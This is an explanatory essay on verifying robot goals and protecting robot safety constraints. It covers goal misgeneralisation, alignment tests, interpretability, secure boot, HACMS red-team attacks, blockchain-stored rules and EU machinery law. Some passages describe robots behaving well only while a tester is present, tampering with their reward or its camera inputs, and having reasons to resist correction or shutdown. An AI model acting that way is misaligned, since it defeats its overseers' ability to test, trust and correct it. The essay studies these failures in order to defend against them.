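The clearing robot shows goal misgeneralisation, like the laundry robot that keeps putting shirts in the top right corner after somebody has moved the pile. The clearing robot's training reward was correct, so making the reward unhackable would not have prevented the problem.

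Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition and the first experimental demonstrations. Their definition compares two explanations of a run τ. Either an "agent" produced it by pursuing some reward R, or a "device" d produced it by following a rule with no reward behind it. Averaging over all the candidates, with weights η for how plausible each one is beforehand, gives

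p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if, in an environment unlike its training, it earns low reward and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average. A robot that flails aimlessly also earns low reward, but the device explanation fits its behaviour better. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world. For their video-game experiments, they proposed a plausible substitute goal and checked whether it fitted the policy's behaviour.

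In CoinRun, the best known of these games, the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained policy usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. Placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common. Even a policy trained without those levels missed the coin somewhat less often than one that ignored coins would have, so its learned goal was not purely "go right".

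Policies trained in other games also learned substitute goals. One policy, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another earned reward for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When given more keys than it could use, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broader definition that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task but behaves consistently with a different goal. The definition does not require the system to contain any representation of a goal.

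In one experiment, a simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it shared the world with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the partner and kept receiving penalties, although it could observe its own reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This was a failure of capability, and it led to fewer penalties because an agent that does nothing useful also avoids most of them.

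If a robot has learned the wrong goal, more skill can make its behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when a policy plans towards the wrong goal, a better model of the world helps it reach that goal.

More varied training helps, as the 2% of levels did. Ordinary training raises the average reward, which a mistake confined to rare situations barely lowers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising the worst regret instead, meaning the largest gap in any situation between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy gets. Goal misgeneralisation is possible when ordinary training is approximate, but not when training for minimax regret is approximate. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary randomisation, though they did not always find a policy with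 the lowest worst-case regret. The method can only search situations that the developers' environment can generate, so someone still has to think of including objects such as laundry baskets.

### Robot arms that return to a place

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for something similar in VLAs. One of their policies puts a tin of soup in a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres, the policy put the soup on the floor. They also cite tests by other researchers in which two well-known VLAs failed every time after small shifts in the objects' positions.

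To find the cause, the researchers recorded a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, during one task, then wrote them into the same network while it faced a different scene and instruction. If the activations stood for "pick up the cup", the arm should reach for the cup in the new scene. In simulation, π0.5 instead retraced the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two of the other four VLAs, at 52% and 57%.

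They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. With the recorded activations, the arm carried out the recorded task instead of the instructed one in 44 of 52 trials, compared with none of 49 trials without the intervention. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and either grasped nothing or picked up whatever was there.

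This shows that the activations near the network's output encode a position in space. Without the intervention, though, the same arm went to the moved object, so the result does not show that the robot normally pursues positions rather than objects.

The tests with altered instructions come closer to goal misgeneralisation. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 attempts. With no instruction, its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene gives strong clues about what to do, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where it doesn't. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that naming an object absent from the scene barely affected the predicted movements of π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, but reversing "left" and "right" had a large effect.

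These policies may have learned to do whatever the scene usually calls for, and to use the instruction only when the scene doesn't determine what to do. Alternatively, π0.5 may be unable to process the word "not". By Shah and colleagues' definition, the first would be a misgeneralised goal and the second a missing capability. Training the policy briefly on negated instructions could help tell which is right. If it quickly learned to obey them, it probably already had the capability.

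### Many rewards fit the same conduct

An engineer usually cannot work out a robot's reward just by watching it, because many rewards would make the same behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. They always include the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy earns the same total under it.

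In the kitchen, let a robot's reward be

w_dish × (cups in the dishwasher) + w_bin × (cups in the bin) + w_time × (seconds).

The loader's weights are (100, 0, −1) and the clearer's are (100, 100, −1). With the bin blocked, the robot chooses only between the dishwasher and leaving the cup. A trip to the dishwasher is optimal whenever

w_dish + 40 w_time ≥ 0.

The weight w_bin does not appear. A robot that valued a cup in the bin at a million points would behave identically. By blocking the bin, the filter removes the evidence about how much the robot values using it. With the filter off, the choice of the dishwasher would also require

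w_dish − w_bin + 25 w_time ≥ 0,

which the clearer fails.

Ng and Russell added criteria to select one reward from the set, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These criteria help train a new robot to imitate an expert, but they don't establish which reward, if any, describes the robot under observation. Watching the robot in many different environments narrows the set, provided it always acts optimally.

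Real robots make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered what happens when the observer doesn't know how good the agent is at getting what it wants. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Then for any reward at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour. A robot that carries cups to the dishwasher could have

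- a reward of zero, and a planner that outputs this behaviour whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for each movement it actually makes, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for each of those movements, and a planner that takes the lowest.

Scientists normally discard such explanations as contrived and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because all three are about as simple as an explanation can be, each needing a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible account, with a reward and a realistic set of weaknesses, takes longer to write down. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible account also gives an equally simple account with the opposite goal.

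They studied human preferences, but the mathematics applies equally to a robot. If a robot drops one cup in twenty into the bin, it may be trying to load the cups and sometimes missing, or trying to clear them away and usually loading them out of habit. To decide between these, an engineer has to assume something about which actions count as mistakes. Knowing how the robot was built can make that assumption reasonable, but observing more behaviour can't remove the need for it.

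### A short test for rewards

Nobody needs to know a robot's exact reward, though, if every reward it might have would lead it to act well. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, used this to design something like a driving test. Let V*(s) be the highest total that any policy can earn from situation s, scored by the person's reward, and let V^π(s) be what the robot's policy π earns by the same measure. The robot is ε-value aligned if

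V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every situation s.

Brown and colleagues proved that a short test can certify exact alignment (ε = 0) if the robot acts optimally for some reward of its own, and if both that reward and the person's are weighted sums of the same known features. For each situation, the tester compares the features that follow from an action that is best under the person's reward with those that follow from a worse action. If the best action also scores strictly higher under the robot's weights in every comparison, any behaviour that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's.

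In the kitchen example, suppose the person's weights are (100, −200, −1), so that throwing a cup away is worse than leaving it. The person values using the dishwasher at 60, using the bin at −215 and leaving the cup at 0. With the filter off, the test checks whether the robot prefers the dishwasher to the bin and to leaving the cup. The table gives the margin by which each robot prefers the dishwasher.

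| Robot's weights | Over the bin | Over leaving the cup | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader (100, 0, −1) | 75 | 60 | Pass |
| Clearer (100, 100, −1) | −25 | 60 | Fail |
| Robot in a hurry (100, 0, −3) | 25 | −20 | Fail |
| Robot with no preferences (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Fail |

The robot with no preferences fails because the margins must be above zero. It might use the dishwasher, but it might do anything else.

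The loader passes the test even though it has learned nothing against throwing cups in the bin, because the test only verifies its choices in this kitchen. If the dishwasher were 120 seconds away and the table had to be cleared for guests, the loader would value the dishwasher at −20 and the bin at −15. It would then throw the cups away, although the person would still choose the dishwasher.

Brown and colleagues give the example of an island grid where the person assigns 50 points for reaching the goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for each step in water. Two questions are enough to determine whether any robot that meets the assumptions is aligned there. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to certify approximate alignment across every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must be able to build those environments freely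 and find out everything the robot would do in them.

Most people can't write down their weights, so the researchers also generated tests from a person's choices between pairs of simulated car journeys. When a computer simulated the person's choices, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of these tests needed only six questions. In a pilot with real human choices, accuracy was 72%.

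### A robot with no reward to ask about

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no explicit list of reward weights for a tester to inspect. The tester could ask it questions in words, but its answers would be evidence about its actions only if the same reward governed both the answers and the actions. Otherwise the tester can only watch what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in a world with finitely many situations. A policy that randomly throws away one cup in a thousand has about a 90% chance of completing 100 trials without throwing one away.

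The tester also has to draw conclusions about situations that never came up in the test. The theorem allows this by assuming that a single reward explains the robot's behaviour in every situation. Without that assumption, a robot that behaves well in one kitchen could still behave badly in another.

The other assumption, that the tester knows all the relevant features, fails if the robot can recognise the test. Suppose a third robot has the clearer's weights plus a weight of −150 for using the bin while a tester is present. During the test the bin is worth 100 − 150 − 15 = −65, so the robot prefers the dishwasher and passes both questions. Once the tester leaves, the bin is worth 85 again. Training could produce the same pattern without the robot intending any deception, for example if developers always penalised the bin under laboratory lighting.

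The tester could add "tester present" to the list of features, but would then have to find out how the robot behaves when no tester is there. Hidden cameras and ordinary-looking tests help, but they don't restore the guarantee, because some other cue might still distinguish the test from everyday use.

### Looking inside the network

Since behaviour can't show which goal a robot has learned, researchers have started to examine the networks themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied neurons in certain layers, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the network's output, scaled by how active the neuron is. The pattern favours some words over others, which suggests what the neuron represents. Many neurons still corresponded to recognisable concepts after training on robot data. The researchers picked out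 groups of neurons for concepts such as "slow" and "low" and held their activity at a chosen level while the network ran.

In simulation, activating "fast" neurons produced movements about 28% larger on average than activating "slow" ones. When a physical UR5 arm carried a toy to a basket, activating the "low" group produced the lowest path and worked better than adding "low" to the instruction. Activating the "high" group made little difference. In the speed test, activating "slow" neurons made the commands smaller and activating "fast" ones had little effect, but the arm carried out only the unaltered commands. Häon and colleagues warn that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a neuron's meaning can change between models and tasks.

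Speed and height describe how a robot moves, while a goal is the result it tries to bring about. Grant and colleagues came closer to identifying a goal. In four of five VLAs, they could make the network choose a particular task without an instruction by editing its activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. However, the edit selects among tasks the network already performs, and it doesn't reveal whether the network takes "put the cup away" to mean putting it in the dishwasher or just taking it off the table.

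In their experiments, a simple classifier could also tell from the activations, with over 99% accuracy, which kind of instruction a network had received, even where the instruction hardly affected what the robot did. Finding "dishwasher" in the activations would therefore not show that the robot was aiming for the dishwasher. An engineer also can't easily show that a concept plays no part in the robot's behaviour. When Grant and colleagues removed single features that they had linked to a concept, behaviour didn't change in 28% to 92% of the combinations they tried, depending on the model, probably because other features carried the same information.

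The tools themselves need checking on each model, because a tool that works on one may fail on another. Wulff and Cangelosi compared a fast approximate method for finding the layers that matter with a slower direct one. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.95 on GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 on π0.5.

Interpretability cannot yet verify a robot's goal, because that would require an exact statement of the goal in terms of the network's workings. So far it is more useful for deciding which behaviour to test. If a network's activations encode where a cup used to stand, an engineer knows to move the cup and watch where the arm goes.

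## Protecting the rules from owners and outsiders

What engineers prove about a robot's monitor or find inside its network applies only to the software they examined, so it may no longer describe the robot if somebody later replaces that software or edits the list of forbidden rooms. Premise 5 is that people can protect the constraints from alteration. How hard that is depends on who wants to alter them and what that person can access.

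### Who might change the rules

| Who | What they can reach | Robots affected at once |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The machine itself, its settings, and the instructions it receives | Usually one |
| Outsider | Its network connections, and anything it can see or hear | Possibly every robot of that model |
| Supplier | Parts and software before delivery, and updates afterwards | Every robot with that part or update |

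An owner may have an innocent reason to change a rule, such as wanting the robot to put towels away in a bathroom it is not allowed to enter. Another may want to use the robot to spy on somebody in the house. Either owner can work on the robot undisturbed for years.

Outsiders work from a distance, but a single weakness may let them take control of a whole fleet. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe in *The HACMS program* how two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a motorway in 2015, which led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Security researchers have found serious weaknesses in commercial robots too.

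Suppliers include the firm that makes the camera and the robot's own manufacturer, which can usually change anything.

A person can also defeat a rule without changing its text. The rule "Keep out of the bathroom" depends on a map that marks the bathroom, sensors that locate the robot, and a program that compares the two. All of these need protection too.

### Knowing which software is running

The standard defences use two tools from cryptography, hashes and digital signatures. A hash turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one word of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. To create a digital signature, the manufacturer signs the file's fingerprint with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly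 that file.

Secure boot checks signatures when the robot starts. A small program, permanently fixed in a chip at the factory, checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the software that applies the rules. If the chain also covers the rule file and an owner has edited that file, the robot either fails to start or restores a clean copy.

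Because updates are signed, the robot can run the same check on software that arrives later. Each update also carries a version number, so the robot can reject an old release whose flaws have become public.

A hardware key is a private key that a security chip generates and never releases. To identify a robot, a verifier sends it a random number, the chip signs the number, and the verifier checks the signature with the robot's public key.

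Remote attestation uses such a key to report which software the robot has loaded. As each program loads, the chip updates a running fingerprint m by the rule

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(program)),

where H is the hash and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Changing, removing or reordering any program changes the final value, and no program can set m back until the robot restarts. An insurer, say, could send the robot a random number. The chip signs m together with that number, and the insurer compares m with the value for the approved software. Because the number is new each time, the robot can't answer with an old report.

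| Mechanism | What a valid result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The key holder signed the software the robot started with | Whether that software is any good |
| Signed update | The key holder approved the change | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Hardware key | This particular chip answered | What the rest of the robot is doing |
| Remote attestation | Which software the robot loaded | How that software behaves |

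All of these checks pass even if the manufacturer signs a release whose language model classifies taking away a wheelchair as tidying up. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can also change what it does without changing the fingerprint the chip recorded when the program loaded.

A buyer could use attestation to confirm that their robot runs the same network the company tested, which would make the company's failure statistics relevant to that robot. This stops working if the robot keeps learning at home, because each update changes the network's parameters and therefore its fingerprint. The verifier then can't distinguish learning from tampering unless a trusted party signs every new version.

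These mechanisms also move authority from the person who has the machine to whoever holds the signing key. They can stop an owner from deleting a rule, but not the manufacturer or a thief who has stolen the key.

### What the HACMS attackers could not do

The best evidence that software can keep determined attackers out comes from aircraft. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ended in 2017, DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid researchers to rebuild the software of several vehicles using machine-checked proofs. Before the rebuilding began, a Red Team of professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in all the vehicles and took over a small quadcopter in flight. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues,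 2018), they also compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot, within an hour.

The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software and proved that

- its programs use memory only in permitted ways, which rules out a large family of attacks;
- it discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials;
- every valid message that reaches it eventually reaches the motor controller.

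The last of these doesn't cover jamming, which can stop a message from arriving. The Red Team had another six weeks with the new version, again with all the source code, but could not break in by radio.

In the next phase, the researchers divided each vehicle's mission computer into isolated partitions and put unverified software, including the camera program, in one of them. They gave the Red Team administrator rights inside that partition, as if the attackers had already broken into it. During a quadcopter flight, the attackers destroyed the camera program but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a repeat of the test on the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots on board. The attackers failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

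The final phase added a geofence, a monitor that overrides all other behaviour to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The geofence is the kind of constraint premise 3 describes, with the protection premise 5 requires. Fisher and colleagues report demonstrations involving a disloyal maintenance worker who loaded malicious software and a camera that arrived with such software already installed. Neither could make the Little Bird leave its area, so the protection worked against an insider and a supplier as well as an outsider.

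The programme did not try to protect the vehicles from their legitimate users. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what such a user may do with a military vehicle. They saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over an authorised user's identity. The programme also excluded attacks that need physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct.

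A household robot built on the same assumptions would let its owner, but not a stranger, delete the bathroom rule. A designer could give owners fewer rights, but somebody else would then have to decide which changes to allow.

In its final report, the Red Team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and identified no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed. DARPA goes further in its account of its own programme, saying that nobody has hacked the system since, including at a public challenge at the DEF CON security conference. In 2023 DARPA selected HACMS as its most impactful programme, judged ten years on, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

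### What the seL4 proof covers

The partitions depended on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and it controls which memory and devices each program may use. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its proof of correctness is about 480,000 lines long. Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took 11 more. The researchers spent another nine person-years on the tools they needed.

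The proof shows that the code meets its specification. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces access rights and, if suitably configured, stops information from passing between partitions. Even a cleverly written program in the camera partition therefore can't overwrite the geofence.

According to Klein (2009), the original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management, and hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. The proof described in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still excludes the boot code, about 1,200 lines, and covers the kernel only after it has loaded correctly. Secure boot can help by checking that the robot is loading the intended kernel. The seL4 project also warns that some properties are available only on certain platforms and configurations.

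Such assumptions do fail. Fisher and colleagues describe a test in which John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, found 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert, which had a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. The test found no bugs in the proved part in about six years of computing time. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk for users of the seL4 kernel, Andronick cautions that inappropriate claims about the kernel's verification could have serious consequences in real systems.

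On a laundry robot, a kernel like seL4 could keep the safety filter in one partition and the five-billion-parameter policy in another, with only the filter connected to the motors. Attackers who took over the policy could then propose any movement, but they couldn't alter the filter or switch it off. Isolation wouldn't protect the filter from false information, though. If the attackers also took over the camera software, they could hide a person from the filter, and it would approve a collision.

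### Putting the rules on a blockchain

Signed updates leave a manufacturer free to rewrite its robots' rules in private. OpenMind, a San Francisco company that makes software for robots, wants to publish the rules where nobody can change them unnoticed. In *How do you trust a robot you've never met?*, its chief executive, Liphardt (2025), points out that people rely on ratings, training and track records when they trust a driver or a doctor, and that robots have nothing comparable. He also notes that someone across the world could use a compromised household robot to open the front door from inside.

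OpenMind's robots therefore download their rules from the Ethereum blockchain when they start up. This is a public record that many computers keep in identical copies, so no single company can rewrite it. OpenMind also publishes its software and logs the ordinary-language messages between a robot's AI modules, so that people can examine the robot's decisions.

Public rules have two advantages over privately signed updates. Customers, regulators and journalists can all read the same text, and a company that weakens a rule leaves a dated record that it can't erase.

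The technical design is in a proposed Ethereum standard by Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7777*. It uses smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. A "charter" contract holds numbered versions of a rule set, and an "identity" contract for each robot lists the rules the robot has agreed to follow. The text of a rule passes through several steps before it can affect a movement:

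1. The charter's owner stores a rule set, and the contract gives it a version number.
2. The robot asks an internet server connected to Ethereum for a particular version.
3. The robot's software decodes the reply and inserts the text into the prompts of the language models that choose its actions.
4. The models output commands such as "forward" or "turn left", and other software turns these into movement.

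The blockchain protects the text at step 1, but only partly. The example code has no function for editing a stored version, but the owner can add a new version at any time. The code also uses a component for upgradeable contracts, and in such a contract whoever controls upgrades could replace the program that supplies the rules. *A Paragraph is All It Takes* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls the rules immutable and also says that people can update them while keeping track of all previous versions. Both can be true only if "immutable" refers to the old versions and not to the rules now in force.

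A critic on an Ethereum forum asked whether control by an owner defeated the purpose. Liphardt and colleagues replied that they expected decentralised organisations to manage the charters, but that the standard leaves the choice to each developer.

The request in step 2 contains the version number, so whoever controls the robot's software decides which rules the robot loads, or whether it loads any. According to OpenMind, its download function returns nothing if the request fails. A designer then has to decide whether the robot should stop, use a saved copy or carry on without rules. The documented procedure sends a request and decodes the server's reply but does not check the reply against the blockchain.

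The record also lasts only as long as people keep running the network that stores it. OpenMind's documentation places the rules on Holesky, a network developers used to test Ethereum software. The Ethereum Foundation's *Holešky Testnet Shutdown Announcement* (2025) said that most of the remaining computers would switch off two weeks after an upgrade called Fusaka. Its *Fusaka Testnet Announcement* (2025) scheduled that upgrade on Holesky for 1 October 2025. OpenMind may have moved the rules since, but a robot still looking for them at the documented address would probably find nothing.

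### Whether the robot obeys the stored text

OpenMind documents a robot constitution about 660 characters long. It consists of Asimov's Three Laws, an instruction to treat humans and other robots with kindness and respect, and a requirement to stay at least 50 cm from people "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". The blockchain preserves this exemption along with the rule, and the text doesn't limit who may instruct the robot to come closer.

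Zhong and colleagues tested the approach on a four-legged Unitree robot. One model described the camera images, other software transcribed speech, and a language model received the descriptions, the transcripts and the rules. They acknowledge that the rules strongly influence the model's output but do not determine it. They typically ran the model at a temperature of 0.9, which allows different answers to the same input.

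The prompt also told the model to behave like a friendly dog, which had an unplanned effect. When the researchers gave the model distance readings so that it could avoid obstacles, the robot turned towards the obstacles instead. They asked why it hadn't avoided a dangerous object 32 cm to its left, and the model answered that it was trying to smell the object, though this may not be the real cause. They fixed the behaviour by adding context to the readings, for example that the object was a human who looked scared. A barrier filter with a 50 cm limit would have acted on the distance alone, whatever character the model was playing.

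The researchers report that the robots consistently behaved safely and that their models often referred to the rules. People in public places tried to manipulate the robots by showing them written instructions, which the robots didn't carry out literally. The report is interim and gives no error rates, so it can't show how often a robot would break a rule.

ERC-7777 includes a function for checking compliance, but in the example code it only checks whether a rule is on the robot's list, not whether the robot has obeyed it. Suppose an owner lists the rule "A robot must keep a 1m distance from humans" and the robot later bumps into somebody. The function still returns "true". The owner can record the violation in a separate field, but the function never reads that field. If the owner removes the rule, the blockchain records the removal publicly and later checks fail.

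Liphardt and colleagues told critics that a trusted party would check behaviour outside the blockchain and record the result. In the example, that party is the owner, though they say it could be somebody else. An independent inspector would make the record more credible, but would still have to find out what the robot did in people's homes.

The standard also has fields for a robot's hardware key and for signed fingerprints of its original and current software. With proper attestation, an outsider could confirm that a robot had loaded version 2 of the rules and the approved software for inserting them into prompts. That would close much of the gap at steps 2 and 3. The example code doesn't provide such attestation, because its internal hardware check only confirms that the contract has issued a random number, without waiting for the chip's signature. The owner can also replace the registered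 key.

Attestation would not change step 4. For the distance rule, a designer could improve that step by having a safety filter read the number 50 from the contract and enforce it directly, so that the public record would hold a constraint instead of a request. This would not work for "a robot cannot harm a human", because only a model can interpret that rule.

### The Asimov Box

Glaser, Bodrova and Silver (2026), in *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots*, start from the possibility that the user is the attacker. They are concerned about dual use, in which somebody uses a robot made for civilian purposes to cause harm. They presented their prototype at Princeton in April 2026.

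In an ordinary robot with a language model, the model turns the user's instructions into motor commands. Because it is designed to be helpful, a user can try to persuade it to bypass any guardrails its developers have added. The Asimov Box separates the system into two sides. On the black side, the model receives the user's prompt and produces a sequence of commands. These travel one way to the red side, which never receives the prompt. The red side's only task is to ensure that the commands follow the rules, and it can amend them before passing them to the motors.

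RoboGuard also shields its rule-reading model from the user's wording. Glaser and colleagues want a hardware and software platform for the separation, so that a user would have no channel for sending arguments to the red side.

The arrangement comes from nuclear verification. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but the host country can't let the inspector see measurements that would reveal the warhead's design. Neither party will trust a device that the other built alone. The Trusted Radiation Identification System, developed with Sandia National Laboratories, therefore has a red side and a black side, with complementary parts from the host and the inspector.

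One weakness of the analogy is that a household robot spends years with its owner and no inspector, whereas inspectors and hosts meet over the device and can each examine it before the measurement. An owner with physical access might bypass or replace the box, so the box would need hardware keys and attestation to show that it was still in place. The separation also has a different purpose in the robot, where it keeps persuasion out of the red side instead of keeping a secret in.

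Separation leaves the red side with less context. If it receives commands to wheel a wheelchair out of a bedroom, it can't determine whether the person in bed asked for this. It has to rely on what the robot can observe and on the rules.

### Testing a metal cube

The prototype's checking procedure, KnowDanger, is meant for cases where observation isn't enough. In the demonstration, a user tells Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube may be aluminium or uranium. If the system is certain the plan is safe, the robot carries it out. If the plan is unsafe or the system has no way to verify it, it silently drops the plan. If the system is uncertain, it orders a physical test. The demonstration included a scale and a Geiger counter, which can distinguish the two metals because uranium is radioactive and about seven times as dense as aluminium.

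KnowDanger combines three existing methods. One, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains too many options, the robot asks for help. Another, IntroPlan, reasons with a store of knowledge to discard unreasonable options. The last, Mind Palace, supplies the idea of running another test only if the value of its information exceeds its cost, where

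value of information = probability that the result changes the decision × benefit of the change.

Suppose the system thinks there is a 10% chance that the cube is uranium. Loading uranium would do 1,000 units of harm, and refusing to load harmless aluminium would waste 10. Without a test, the expected loss is 100 from loading and 9 from refusing, so the system refuses. A test that always identifies the metal would change the decision in 90% of cases and save 10 units each time, so it is worth 9. The system should therefore take a Geiger counter reading that uses up 1 unit, but not order a laboratory analysis that uses up 50.

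Physical tests are a sensible answer to users who lie, since a false description doesn't change a cube's weight. But they work only for dangers that somebody anticipated and equipped the robot to detect. At the 90% level, the guarantee from conformal prediction allows the right answer to be missing in one case in ten. It also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate the system, but a hostile user can look for cases that don't.

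Glaser and colleagues demonstrated the procedure but did not report error rates. Nobody can yet tell how often it misses a dangerous plan or blocks a harmless one, or whether it does better than a guard that doesn't use physical tests.

### Turning the guard around

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield warned in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) that somebody could repurpose a robot's ethical module to cause harm. To protect people, the module has to predict which actions would harm them. A robot trying to cause harm could use the same predictions, and Vanderelst and Winfield argued that the two kinds of robot differ very little.

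This doesn't show that robots are safer without such modules, because a robot without a guard can do damage even if nobody tampers with it. But it does affect how much power a guard should have. An attacker who corrupts a guard that can only block commands may freeze the robot or remove its protection, but if the guard can also write commands, the attacker may gain control of the robot. The Asimov Box can amend commands, so its red side would need at least as much protection as the geofence on the Little Bird.

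### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will make some of this protection a legal duty. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Some older guides give 14 January, but the EU has since corrected that date, according to IBF Solutions' list of changes.

The regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires "protection against corruption". Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it has installed, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not.

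Its requirements for control systems cover malicious attempts by third parties that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor the machine may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. These requirements are the closest legal counterpart to premise 5, and they apply to owners who operate the machine as well as to outsiders. The machine must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.

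Further requirements apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", which includes learned behaviour. They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. They must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

These requirements specify results, and words such as "adequately" leave much of the detail to technical standards. A defined movement space is easy to express as a geofence, but a defined task is harder to express because a robot told to clear the table might throw the cups away.

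The EU has already amended the Machinery Regulation. Since 27 July 2026, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery are to be written into that regulation instead of applying through the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the change to concern that the two laws might overlap.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety function. An AI system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. By this definition, a network that detects people for a safety filter has a safety function, but one that folds laundry probably does not. The Machinery Regulation also excludes many household appliances that other EU laws cover, so whether it applies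 to a domestic humanoid may depend on how the authorities classify the machine.

A manufacturer has a duty to keep a robot correctable, so it cannot make the robot's rules completely permanent. If nobody could change the rules, nobody could add a missing one about wheelchairs. The manufacturer has to leave some authorised way to change them and prevent unauthorised people from using it.

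## When the robot itself could change its goals or its off switch

A robot may itself have a reason to interfere with any authorised way its manufacturer leaves to correct it. A robot that plans ahead might earn more reward, or finish more of its task, if nobody corrected it or switched it off. Signed updates and isolated software make interference harder. Some researchers have instead looked for designs in which the robot would gain nothing by interfering.

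### Two kinds of reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) describe reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. They distinguish between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs.

An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the formula or model that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it. In one hypothetical case, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the formula alone but feeds it false information. For example, a laundry robot whose reward depends on a camera could hold a picture of a neatly folded shirt in front of the lens.

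Opening the wrong drawer was not tampering, because Robometer received accurate images but evaluated them incorrectly. The gripper that blocked its judges' view of the object comes closer to input tampering, although it did not interfere with the camera.

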